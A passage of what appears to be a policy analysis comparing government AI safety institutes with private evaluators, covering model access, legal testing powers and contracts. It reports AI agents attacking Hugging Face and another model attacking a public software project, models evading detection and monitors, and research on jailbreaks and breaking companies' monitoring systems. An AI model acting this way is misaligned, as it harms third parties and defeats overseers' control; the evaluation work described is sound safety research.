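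These tools grew out of problems AISI encountered in its own testing. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how its staff read 6,390 records with automated help and found faults such as refusals and broken tools.

It is harder to establish who uses the tools. NIST, itself a government agency, has used Inspect Scout and helped shape its features. Outside government, Brain Drip, an informal source that explains AI topics, lists METR and Apollo Research among the organisations that adopted Inspect and calls it the standard framework for safety evaluation. If the site is right about METR, that adoption is significant because METR had already built its own framework.

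Inspect meets part of the test for evidence against the innovation claim, since independent evaluators with other choices appear to have adopted it. But AISI built it with Meridian Labs, an outside organisation, and it makes existing kinds of evaluation easier to run rather than introducing a new kind. AISI's red team may have come closer to an invention with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to find attacks that get past the strongest safeguards on AI models, which it published in February 2026. If AI companies now use it to test their own defences, that would be strong evidence against the claim, but whether they do is not publicly known.

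### What private evaluators built

METR created the most influential new measure of these years, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need to do them. METR used it for software engineering, and AISI adapted it to cyber security.

AISI's early estimates were unstable. In November 2025 it calculated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The first figure implies that horizons grow 2.8 times longer in a year, and the second 5.9 times. METR, a leading non-profit, used different tasks and arrived at a similar figure for software, about 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then succeeded almost every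 time on AISI's longest tasks, which left AISI little room to measure further progress. METR also has difficulty measuring the newest models with its tests.

The work of the company Irregular better shows what commercial evaluators can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy showed a wider gap between the two models, at 100 per cent and zero, but Irregular's scenarios still leave room to measure a stronger model. Irregular also tested whether a model can evade detection, and Astra succeeded about half the time, barely better than its predecessor. Evading detection matters in a real attack, and AISI could not have measured it on a range where nobody was monitoring for attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on two groups of Irregular's shorter tests,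 so those tests can no longer measure improvement.

On this evidence, the strong version of the innovation claim is wrong. Public employees have produced useful tools and at least one apparently new method of attack, and their results on Astra went beyond what the developer had emphasised. The weaker version, that private bodies innovate faster, is still plausible. METR's measure was the more original contribution, though METR is a non-profit, and Irregular tested evasion when AISI's hardest range did not. AISI and Irregular have also jointly published research on how much computing an evaluator must allow before a model shows its full ability, and it would be artificial to credit only one sector for that work.

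### Whether the results change decisions

Few outsiders have examined the quality of the institutes' routine work. The main exception is research that AISI submits to journals. Independent referees assessed its large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people before *Science* published them in December 2025. No comparable referee seems to check an evaluation that AISI gives to ministers or to a company before a release. After the July incident, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but readers would learn little from a review of one failure about the accuracy of AISI's other results.

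The effect on companies is also hard to trace. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports a similar claim, but its team attacked a product that people could already use. There seems to be no public count of releases that companies delayed, changed or cancelled because of an institute's tests.

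The process can be incomplete, as it was with GPT-5.5. AISI found a weakness in the model's safeguards before release, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But AISI could not properly test the final version, as Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word and its account of other outside testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and on 28 September AISI published its findings on unsanctioned attacks. OpenAI may have seen those findings before the release and judged its standard safeguards sufficient, in which case AISI informed the decision but did not change it.

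The institutes' influence on government is easier to see. When AISI announced the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also relied on AISI's comparison of open and closed models to warn that during 2027 anyone might be able to download a model with Astra's hacking skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, who cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He acknowledged that his practical advice was not new, but said that organisations now had to act on it more urgently.

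## Access to models and to the companies that build them

A skilled evaluator can learn little about a model if the developer provides it only two days before release, with its safeguards on and no account of how it was trained. Neither governments nor private evaluation firms can solve this by hiring better people, because only the developer can provide the model and the records.

### What each level of access permits

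The table lists five levels of access, and each normally includes the ones above it. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training.

| What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | Flaws that any customer could exploit | Problems in time to prevent their release |
| The model before release, with safeguards on | Whether the safeguards withstand attack | How dangerous the model is if they fail |
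| A version without safeguards, with its written reasoning | The model's underlying abilities, and signs of cheating | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Training data, earlier checkpoints and the model's internals | Whether training encouraged deception or other bad habits | What the model does in the company's daily work |
| Records of internal use, monitoring systems and staff | Whether the company's own agents have misbehaved, and whether anyone noticed | Whatever the company still withholds |

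Even the lowest level can be useful, since it was enough for CAISI to find its two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

METR (2026) had roughly the third level of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. OpenAI also sent outside assessors' instructions for setting up Codex, its coding software. Writing such a guide takes the company little work and could save evaluators days of elicitation, because the developer already knows which settings suit its model. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

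Records of internal use are most useful for detecting rare misbehaviour. Suppose a company's agents try to evade their monitors once in every 10,000 sessions. An evaluator who runs 500 independent tests has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, while the company's logs of 100,000 sessions would contain about ten cases. The logs also show how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested.

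Access to documents and staff lets an evaluator check the company's reasoning as well as its model. Anthropic gave METR (2025) the unredacted version of a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, a draft review by one of its own teams, and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, flaws that no test of a model would have revealed.

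METR has also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In another three-week exercise, at OpenAI, a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and they had a similar result. AISI, a public evaluator, has also attacked the internal monitors of frontier companies, and it published early lessons from this work in July 2026.

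### What developers give the public institutes

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* quotes their main promise of access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The UK's AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute. Later in 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before release.

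AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary collaboration. In May 2026 it added a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind goes furthest beyond testing. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). AISI and the company announced a research agreement alongside it. Google DeepMind (2025) promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI and to publish joint reports. One of the first research subjects was how to monitor a model's chain of thought, which outsiders can study properly only if the developer shows it to them in full.

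The main memorandum is not legally binding, as Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI* reports. It covers much more than security, giving British scientists priority access to the company's research tools and raising the possibility that the government will adopt a version of its Gemini models for civil servants. These benefits give Google DeepMind a reason to cooperate with AISI, but they also give ministers a reason not to upset the company.

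None of this guarantees enough time for testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers disclose. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, AISI had three working days to test it and CAISI had a week. In 2024 AISI had allowed one to two weeks for even its lightest round of automated tests. The hardest tests also take longer now. A typical GPT-6 Astra solution of one of them, Zero Energy, took 42.6 hours, so three days would leave no time to correct a mistake and run the test again.

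Private evaluators had no better access. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before the release, and a second one two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop, and this decision did not delay the release.

Outright refusals are harder to find. In AISI's closest public case, it could not properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. Neither institute seems to publish a list of the models it requested but did not get, so the small number of known refusals is weak evidence that companies rarely refuse.

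### Legal powers to test

The European Commission can require companies to give it access to their models, while AISI has to request it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can require access through an application programming interface (API) or other technical means, including source code. It can do this when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether the company complies, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

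This power could reach at least part of the fourth level in the table. However, the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the EU market, so it gives the Commission a weaker claim to examine a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission must also give reasons for each request and set a deadline, which suits an investigation of a model already on sale better than a quick test before release. After four months, it is too early to judge how well the power works.

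The United States has chosen a voluntary system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber security agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

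Thirty days would be a great improvement on three. But the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a company can still offer less time or none. The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead bodies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, but the Secretary has no other role. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision about a model. The NSA's staff understand network attacks and already handle secrets, so this arrangement may produce good tests. It will do little to improve CAISI's access or tests of biological risk, which the order does not cover.

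Britain still has no law requiring developers to let AISI test frontier models. Such a law could set a minimum testing period and require developers to provide a version without safeguards. AISI could use that access with its current staff.

Governments can sometimes also obtain records through lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the July attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In an American civil case, each side can usually make the other produce relevant documents, which might include records of internal use that no testing agreement covers. However, these records would arrive long after the events, and the state would still need experts to interpret them.

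### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' July attack. The same day, METR published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Redwood Research also published a report.

A month earlier, METR had proposed that outsiders conducting such an investigation should be able to read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This combines the table's fourth and fifth levels of access. A copy of the finished model would not have been enough, because the investigators had to reconstruct what many agents had done over several days inside OpenAI's own systems.

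The public institutes seem to have had no visible part in this work. AISI's publications list includes nothing on the attack, and CAISI appears to have published no findings about it. Both may have advised their governments in private, but when the US Senate took evidence on the incident in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, supplied written testimony on what had happened and how to anticipate similar cases.

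A lack of skill probably does not explain AISI's absence. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked a public software project during an AISI evaluation. It already had the records from that evaluation, but to study the Hugging Face attack it would have needed OpenAI's, and no British law entitled it to them. AISI was also dealing with its own incident at the time, which may have left it few people to spare.

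METR's investigation involved OpenAI employees whom the company could dismiss, a weakness that more staff at METR would not have fixed. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the company was right, other employees now have a reason to say less to outsiders. A legislature could protect people who speak to an official investigator or a licensed private one.

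### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact. The other signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

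Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's first arrangement of this kind. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

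Keeping customer data private will probably do little harm to METR's work. Access to a model's architecture matters more, because the architecture affects how much of the model's reasoning appears as text. An evaluator who can't examine it may find it harder to judge whether a monitor that reads the text will catch misbehavior.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval.

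Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and must not hold shares in the company or depend on it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they also need sufficient access and freedom to publish. A government can supply the expertise and independence by hiring well and enforcing its conflict-of-interest rules, but it needs the company's consent or a law to get access.

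Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can choose its reviewers and end their visit. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, but it could take a harder line in future negotiations.

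OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. It chose four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
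- Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks examining the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make improvements and will publish some of what it learns.

These assessors will see checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, far more than a pre-release test normally allows. Yet thezvi argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The assessments are brief, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI accepted a narrower survey of misbehaviour than METR had proposed.

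The rules on interviews could also hide important findings. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not whether it was serious.

The accord may bring in more companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. By early November, the White House had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An auditor that a company hires within four weeks will presumably start with whatever access that company offers.

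### Whether private regulators would get better access

METR, a private non-profit, has had the deepest known access so far. Besides its place inside Anthropic, it persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published a study of this kind covering four rival developers.

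Supporters of a regulatory market could argue that companies trust private evaluators more than government ones. A contract can specify what an evaluator may see and disclose, and the company can sue if the evaluator breaks it. A government that learns of a dangerous capability may use it for espionage, restrict exports of the model or begin a prosecution. For American developers, AISI is also part of a foreign government, which might pass what it learns to a domestic competitor or lose it to spies. A company could reasonably have these worries even if it trusts the skill of AISI's researchers.

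Companies also have reasons to trust governments more than they trust private evaluators. Public employees can hold security clearances and be prosecuted for leaking secrets. A private evaluator may work for several rival developers, or its staff may move to one of them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But governments can mishandle powerful models too, as AISI did in July.

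METR is also a poor guide to how a commercial regulator would behave, because the regulators in Hadfield and Clark's scheme would depend on fees from the developers they oversee. METR takes no payment from the companies, although it accepts access to their models and credits for using them. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026.

Some evaluators already have closer commercial ties to developers. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic also pays Accenture, and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such arrangements. Before making Goodfire an assessor, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined to sell. Evaluators with so much to gain from a developer may get plenty of access and still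 be reluctant to report what they find.

Being private would not be enough to secure access either. Some years ago, before Anthropic took on SecureBio, a SecureBio employee commented on the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that the organisation wanted to test models for biological risk before release. The employee hoped the US government would require companies to allow this, since otherwise each company could decide for itself.

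A regulatory market would supply part of that compulsion, but it would also let the developer choose its regulator. A regulator that insisted on four weeks of access, a version of the model without safeguards and a search of internal records could lose clients to one that asked for three days. The government would have to write the minimum access into every licence, and it would need its own access to check the regulators' work.

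Parliament or Congress could give the same rights to a public institute directly. In either case, the law would have to cover the time allowed, the versions of the model, the records, and the freedom to publish. But a company can obey a legal demand by sending a million unsorted transcripts, so public and private evaluators would both still need a cooperative engineer to point out the ten that matter. Whichever kind of evaluator the company trusts more might then have an advantage. The evidence that private evaluators have an advantage comes mainly from METR, which charges the companies nothing and has spent years building relationships with them.

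## Work done by contractors, grantees and partner organisations

AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office all pay outside organisations to write or run evaluations. AISI and CAISI also draw on researchers employed by other organisations, so a staff count alone does not show how much of the work their own employees could do.

### Contracts for tests

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, and the department's procurement notices list many of AISI's suppliers and their prices. In February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI hired the security company Pattern Labs for cyber evaluation and advice, without holding a competition. DSIT later changed the contract's end date and raised the price by half, from £195,434 to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024).

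That autumn AISI looked for outside help on a larger scale, hiring a small company, Smarter Society, to run a fund that would buy evaluations from other organisations. AISI needed them to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). Presumably most of the money went to the organisations that wrote the evaluations. Two weeks after the contract began, AISI also announced bounties for new evaluations and agent scaffolds.

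AISI's largest known evaluation contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, in July 2025. It covers research and tests on models' hacking skills and ability to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids and a final value twice the first estimate.

Some smaller contracts support the testing indirectly. The AI company Faculty received £298,630 to improve AISI's account of how attackers might defeat a model's safeguards, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). In 2026 AISI paid RAND Europe, a research institute, £348,959 for six months' work on ways to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026, for the sum; Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* for the supplier).

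In one case, AISI contracted out the recruitment of experts. It runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) says AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the report. The DSIT award notice puts the cost at £720,000. Using an outside employer may also help the writers stay independent of the British government.

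CAISI buys its chemical and biological tests from a standing list of suppliers. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) names Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design, SecureBio and Signature Science. CAISI places individual orders under an agreement that caps spending. Its first order from SecureBio, in October 2025, was worth $331,800, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*.

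NIST hired Analygence, a small company in Maryland, to write tasks that measure frontier models' cyber skills. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, estimates that the order would employ about 13 people full time. CAISI has also looked for companies to host open models. Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that these companies would have to get a new model running quickly and provide reliable service while CAISI tested it.

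The EU AI Office has contracted out a wider range of tasks than either institute. Five of the six lots in its tender each cover one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to model each risk, propose thresholds and build tests. They also carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request, and brief the Office on new developments. The remaining lot pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents.

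The non-profit FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

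| Buyer | Contractor and task | Period | Maximum value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Smarter Society: fund for outside evaluations | October 2024 to March 2025 | £2.3 million | DSIT |
| AISI | Rethink Priorities UK: cyber and autonomy | From July 2025 | £5 million | DSIT |
| CAISI | Five suppliers: chemical and biological tests | From August 2025, for up to five years | $3 million | NIST |
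| CAISI | Analygence: cyber tasks | September 2025 to August 2026 | $2.1 million | HigherGov |
| EU AI Office | Six lots | About three years from early 2026 | €9.08 million | European Commission |

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports the Commission's budget, which is divided among six lots. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives €1.8 million for the lot that FAR.AI leads, or about €600,000 a year shared by six organisations. At a full cost of €150,000 per person, that would pay for four people.

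The AISI contracts described so far total about £9 million since early 2024, roughly one-seventh of AISI's current annual funding. The true total is higher because this figure leaves out chemistry and biology contracts, but AISI's own staff probably still do most of its testing.

CAISI is harder to judge. By late 2025 NIST had committed about $1.1 million to SecureBio and Analygence, or about 8 per cent of CAISI's yearly budget of $15 million, including the loan. But if HigherGov is right that a single order employed 13 people, that is more than half the number that Congress's annual $10 million would support inside the centre.

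### Grants for research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses grants to fund research that may take years to produce anything an evaluator can use. By February 2026 its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, had £27 million from AISI and other backers and had chosen its first 60 projects. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so about one in thirteen succeeded. Grants could be up to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

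AISI also had to judge the scientific merit of applications. It shortlisted 101 proposals, and its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. Choosing among mathematicians and economists takes expertise, but the grantees will be the ones to make any discoveries.

The funding has not been steady. In February, the UK government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round. By August, AISI was telling researchers it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An institute that wants universities to build teams in its field needs a more predictable timetable.

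AISI had earlier made 20 grants for "systemic safety", which concerns the effects of AI on society and infrastructure. Each grant was for up to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million.

### Partnerships and borrowed staff

Other parts of government supply knowledge that few contractors have. CAISI works with the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts. One of its members, the Department of Energy, owns most of the national laboratories. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, citing NIST, reports that evaluators from several agencies take part in CAISI's tests and that the centre has completed more than 40. An office with money for a few dozen people would probably have struggled to run that many tests alone.

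Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI tighten its security after the July 2026 incident, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Reliance on these partners gives little support to the recruitment claim, because they are public employees too. It shows that the state's experts are spread across agencies. CAISI also lends expertise to other agencies. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) test AI systems before federal agencies use them, according to GSA.

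In December 2025 CAISI invited outsiders to work with it as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations, as well as in federal jobs. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* asked for engineers, biologists, cyber specialists and measurement experts. Guest researchers at NIST normally stay on another employer's payroll, so CAISI can bring them in despite the federal pay ceiling and its own small budget. The arrangement suits a professor on sabbatical, but a guest from an AI developer would bring the same conflict of interest as a secondment. CAISI has not published how many guests it has taken or where they came from.

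One collaboration with a non-profit is public. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on how to test AI when one side cannot show its data, model or questions to the other. For example, CAISI may not want a developer to train on its secret questions about weapons, and the developer may not want to hand over its secret model. OpenMined writes software that lets people run calculations on data they cannot see, and the partners will study whether it can make such tests possible. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with its partner but cannot pay it, so counts of contracts leave this work out.

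### Does buying in work confirm the premise?

Supporters of regulatory markets can argue that governments might not need these contractors if they could readily hire the experts themselves. CAISI paid Analygence to write cyber tasks for frontier models, which is central to CAISI's own job. AISI already had more than 30 technical staff when it sought outside suppliers to massively increase its testing. The EU AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers of the three, buys help with nearly every step from risk modelling to red-teaming.

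An institute that can hire its own experts may still have good reasons to pay outsiders for some work. It may need a virologist for only six weeks, or have money for a project but no permission to create permanent posts. A new model may also be due before the institute can fill a vacancy. Technical agencies with excellent staff also buy in work, and DARPA's managers pay outside teams for all their research.

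The suppliers FAR.AI and SecureBio, like METR, built up their skills as non-profits without a regulatory market, so they are weak evidence for creating one. Governments also pass knowledge to outside organisations through tools such as Inspect.

AISI bought advice on cyber evaluation from Pattern Labs in early 2024 and has since built its own simulated networks, which suggests that it learned how to do the work. But it still bought cyber tests in 2025, as part of a much larger contract.

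How much work an institute buys matters less than whether its staff can specify a task and recognise a bad result. A practical check is whether the institute could repeat or refute a contractor's finding without the contractor's help.

Under one of AISI's chemistry and biology contracts, the supplier writes the questions and grading rubrics and provides human experts whose answers and grades serve as a comparison. AISI gives "detailed guidance" for each item, according to Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*. The supplier might then report that a new model does as well as expert chemists.

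AISI could easily run the model again, since it would have the questions and its own testing software. It could also check the answer key without rewriting it. If 10 of 200 questions had wrong answers and a competent chemist at AISI checked 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 81 per cent. A few good specialists can therefore supervise a much larger team of question writers. Without a chemist on staff, AISI might find none of the errors.

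The comparison with human experts would be harder to check. If the supplier had recruited tired graduate students, the model would look better than it should, and AISI would have to pay a new group to find out. Stotles' *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* shows that AISI has also sought outside help calibrating its automatic graders. If one supplier wrote the rubric, graded the sample answers and calibrated the software against those grades, AISI would need grades from somebody else, because the software could copy the supplier's mistakes and still appear accurate.

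AISI therefore probably passes the test for the model's score, but would need a second supplier to check the comparison with people. This judgement is based on how the work is organised, because there seems to be no public case in which AISI overruled a contractor.

Judging contractors' work is harder for the EU AI Office. Its contractors help to decide what counts as dangerous, build the tests and may also run them. If the Commission fined a company, the company could challenge the result in court, where officials would have to defend the method themselves. Some of them seem able to do so. According to the European Commission, nine members of the Office's staff co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Science* on how to keep AI risk evaluations proportionate. This is good evidence that they can judge the design of an evaluation, but weaker evidence that they could find a mistake in a virology question.

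The Office can also consult a scientific panel on enforcement. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 and said it would appoint members as individuals, which makes it easier for them to criticise a contractor. But part-time advisers can help only if someone in the Office notices something to ask about.

### Conflicts, scarce suppliers and lost knowledge

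A contracted evaluator may earn money from the companies whose models it tests. Faculty, which worked on safeguards for AISI in 2024, now has commercial ties to Anthropic. Pattern Labs appears to be the company now called Irregular, which has tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't show that either firm's earlier work for AISI was biased, but either could have had future clients in mind.

Grants can create a milder conflict of interest. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. The journalist Tom Quinn lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the other backers. AISI tests models from several of these companies. The money funds researchers, not AISI's tests, and the reviewers and moderation board offer some protection. But AISI would still lose a useful partner if it fell out with OpenAI.

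The published award notices for Rethink Priorities and for CAISI's five suppliers contain no rule against working for AI developers, though the contracts may include one. Publishing each supplier's income from developers would take little effort and would let readers judge for themselves. A complete ban on such work could leave a government with hardly anyone to hire in biology, where there seem to be few suppliers.

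The pool of specialist suppliers is small. SecureBio, for example, is one of CAISI's five suppliers, a member of the consortium that works for the EU AI Office and one of Anthropic's evaluators. It plans to bring its Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework (SecureBio, 2026). If American officials and Anthropic also used the test, a flaw in it would affect all three sets of results, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. In cyber security, only two companies bid for the CAISI order that Analygence won, though NIST had limited bidding to small businesses. AISI's contract drew 18 bids, which suggests a larger market for general research on AI but doesn't show how many of the bidders could do the work well.

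Having five suppliers on its list gives CAISI some protection, because it could assign two of them the same task and compare the results. That would cost more, but it would help officials who lack the knowledge to judge a single answer.

Some safeguards keep the tests secret. The Commission wants its newly built tests to remain private to it, so that developers cannot train on them. This protects new tests better than established ones, which developers may already know. NIST specified in its notice on hosting models that the host should not keep the data from CAISI's tests, since a record of the questions could be as useful to a developer as the questions themselves.

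Knowledge is harder to keep when a contract ends. In June 2026 DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue specialist security and programme support at AISI, citing the need for "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026). Such a supplier can charge more, because the institute would have to stop work while a replacement learned the job. Analygence's order was due to end on 31 August 2026, a month before CAISI listed all its teams as not hiring. If nobody at CAISI had worked closely with the company, the centre would have kept the cyber tasks but lost the people who knew which earlier versions of them had failed and why.

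An institute can reduce this loss by having its own staff build part of each test alongside the supplier. The AI Office's workshops with its contractors may do this for risk modelling. For tests, the contract would also need to require the supplier to hand over its code, failed attempts and notes. The institute would then need an engineer with enough time to study them before the supplier left.

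## Whether the British result carries over to other states and to ordinary regulators

AISI's record shows that one government could hire more than 100 technical staff to test frontier models. Other governments have tried with less money, stricter rules or a different purpose. Some of their institutes are small because people would not take the jobs, and others because governments never created the jobs. Only the first group is evidence that governments struggle to recruit AI experts. Most regulators, such as those for medicines and banks, do not test frontier models, so AISI's success may be weak evidence about whether they can hire the experts they need.

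### The EU AI Office

In May 2024 the European Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in its new AI Office, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. It had done so by the middle of 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in a parliamentary answer that more than 40 of the staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, worked in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). This unit oversees the most capable models, so it is the closest match to AISI's technical teams.

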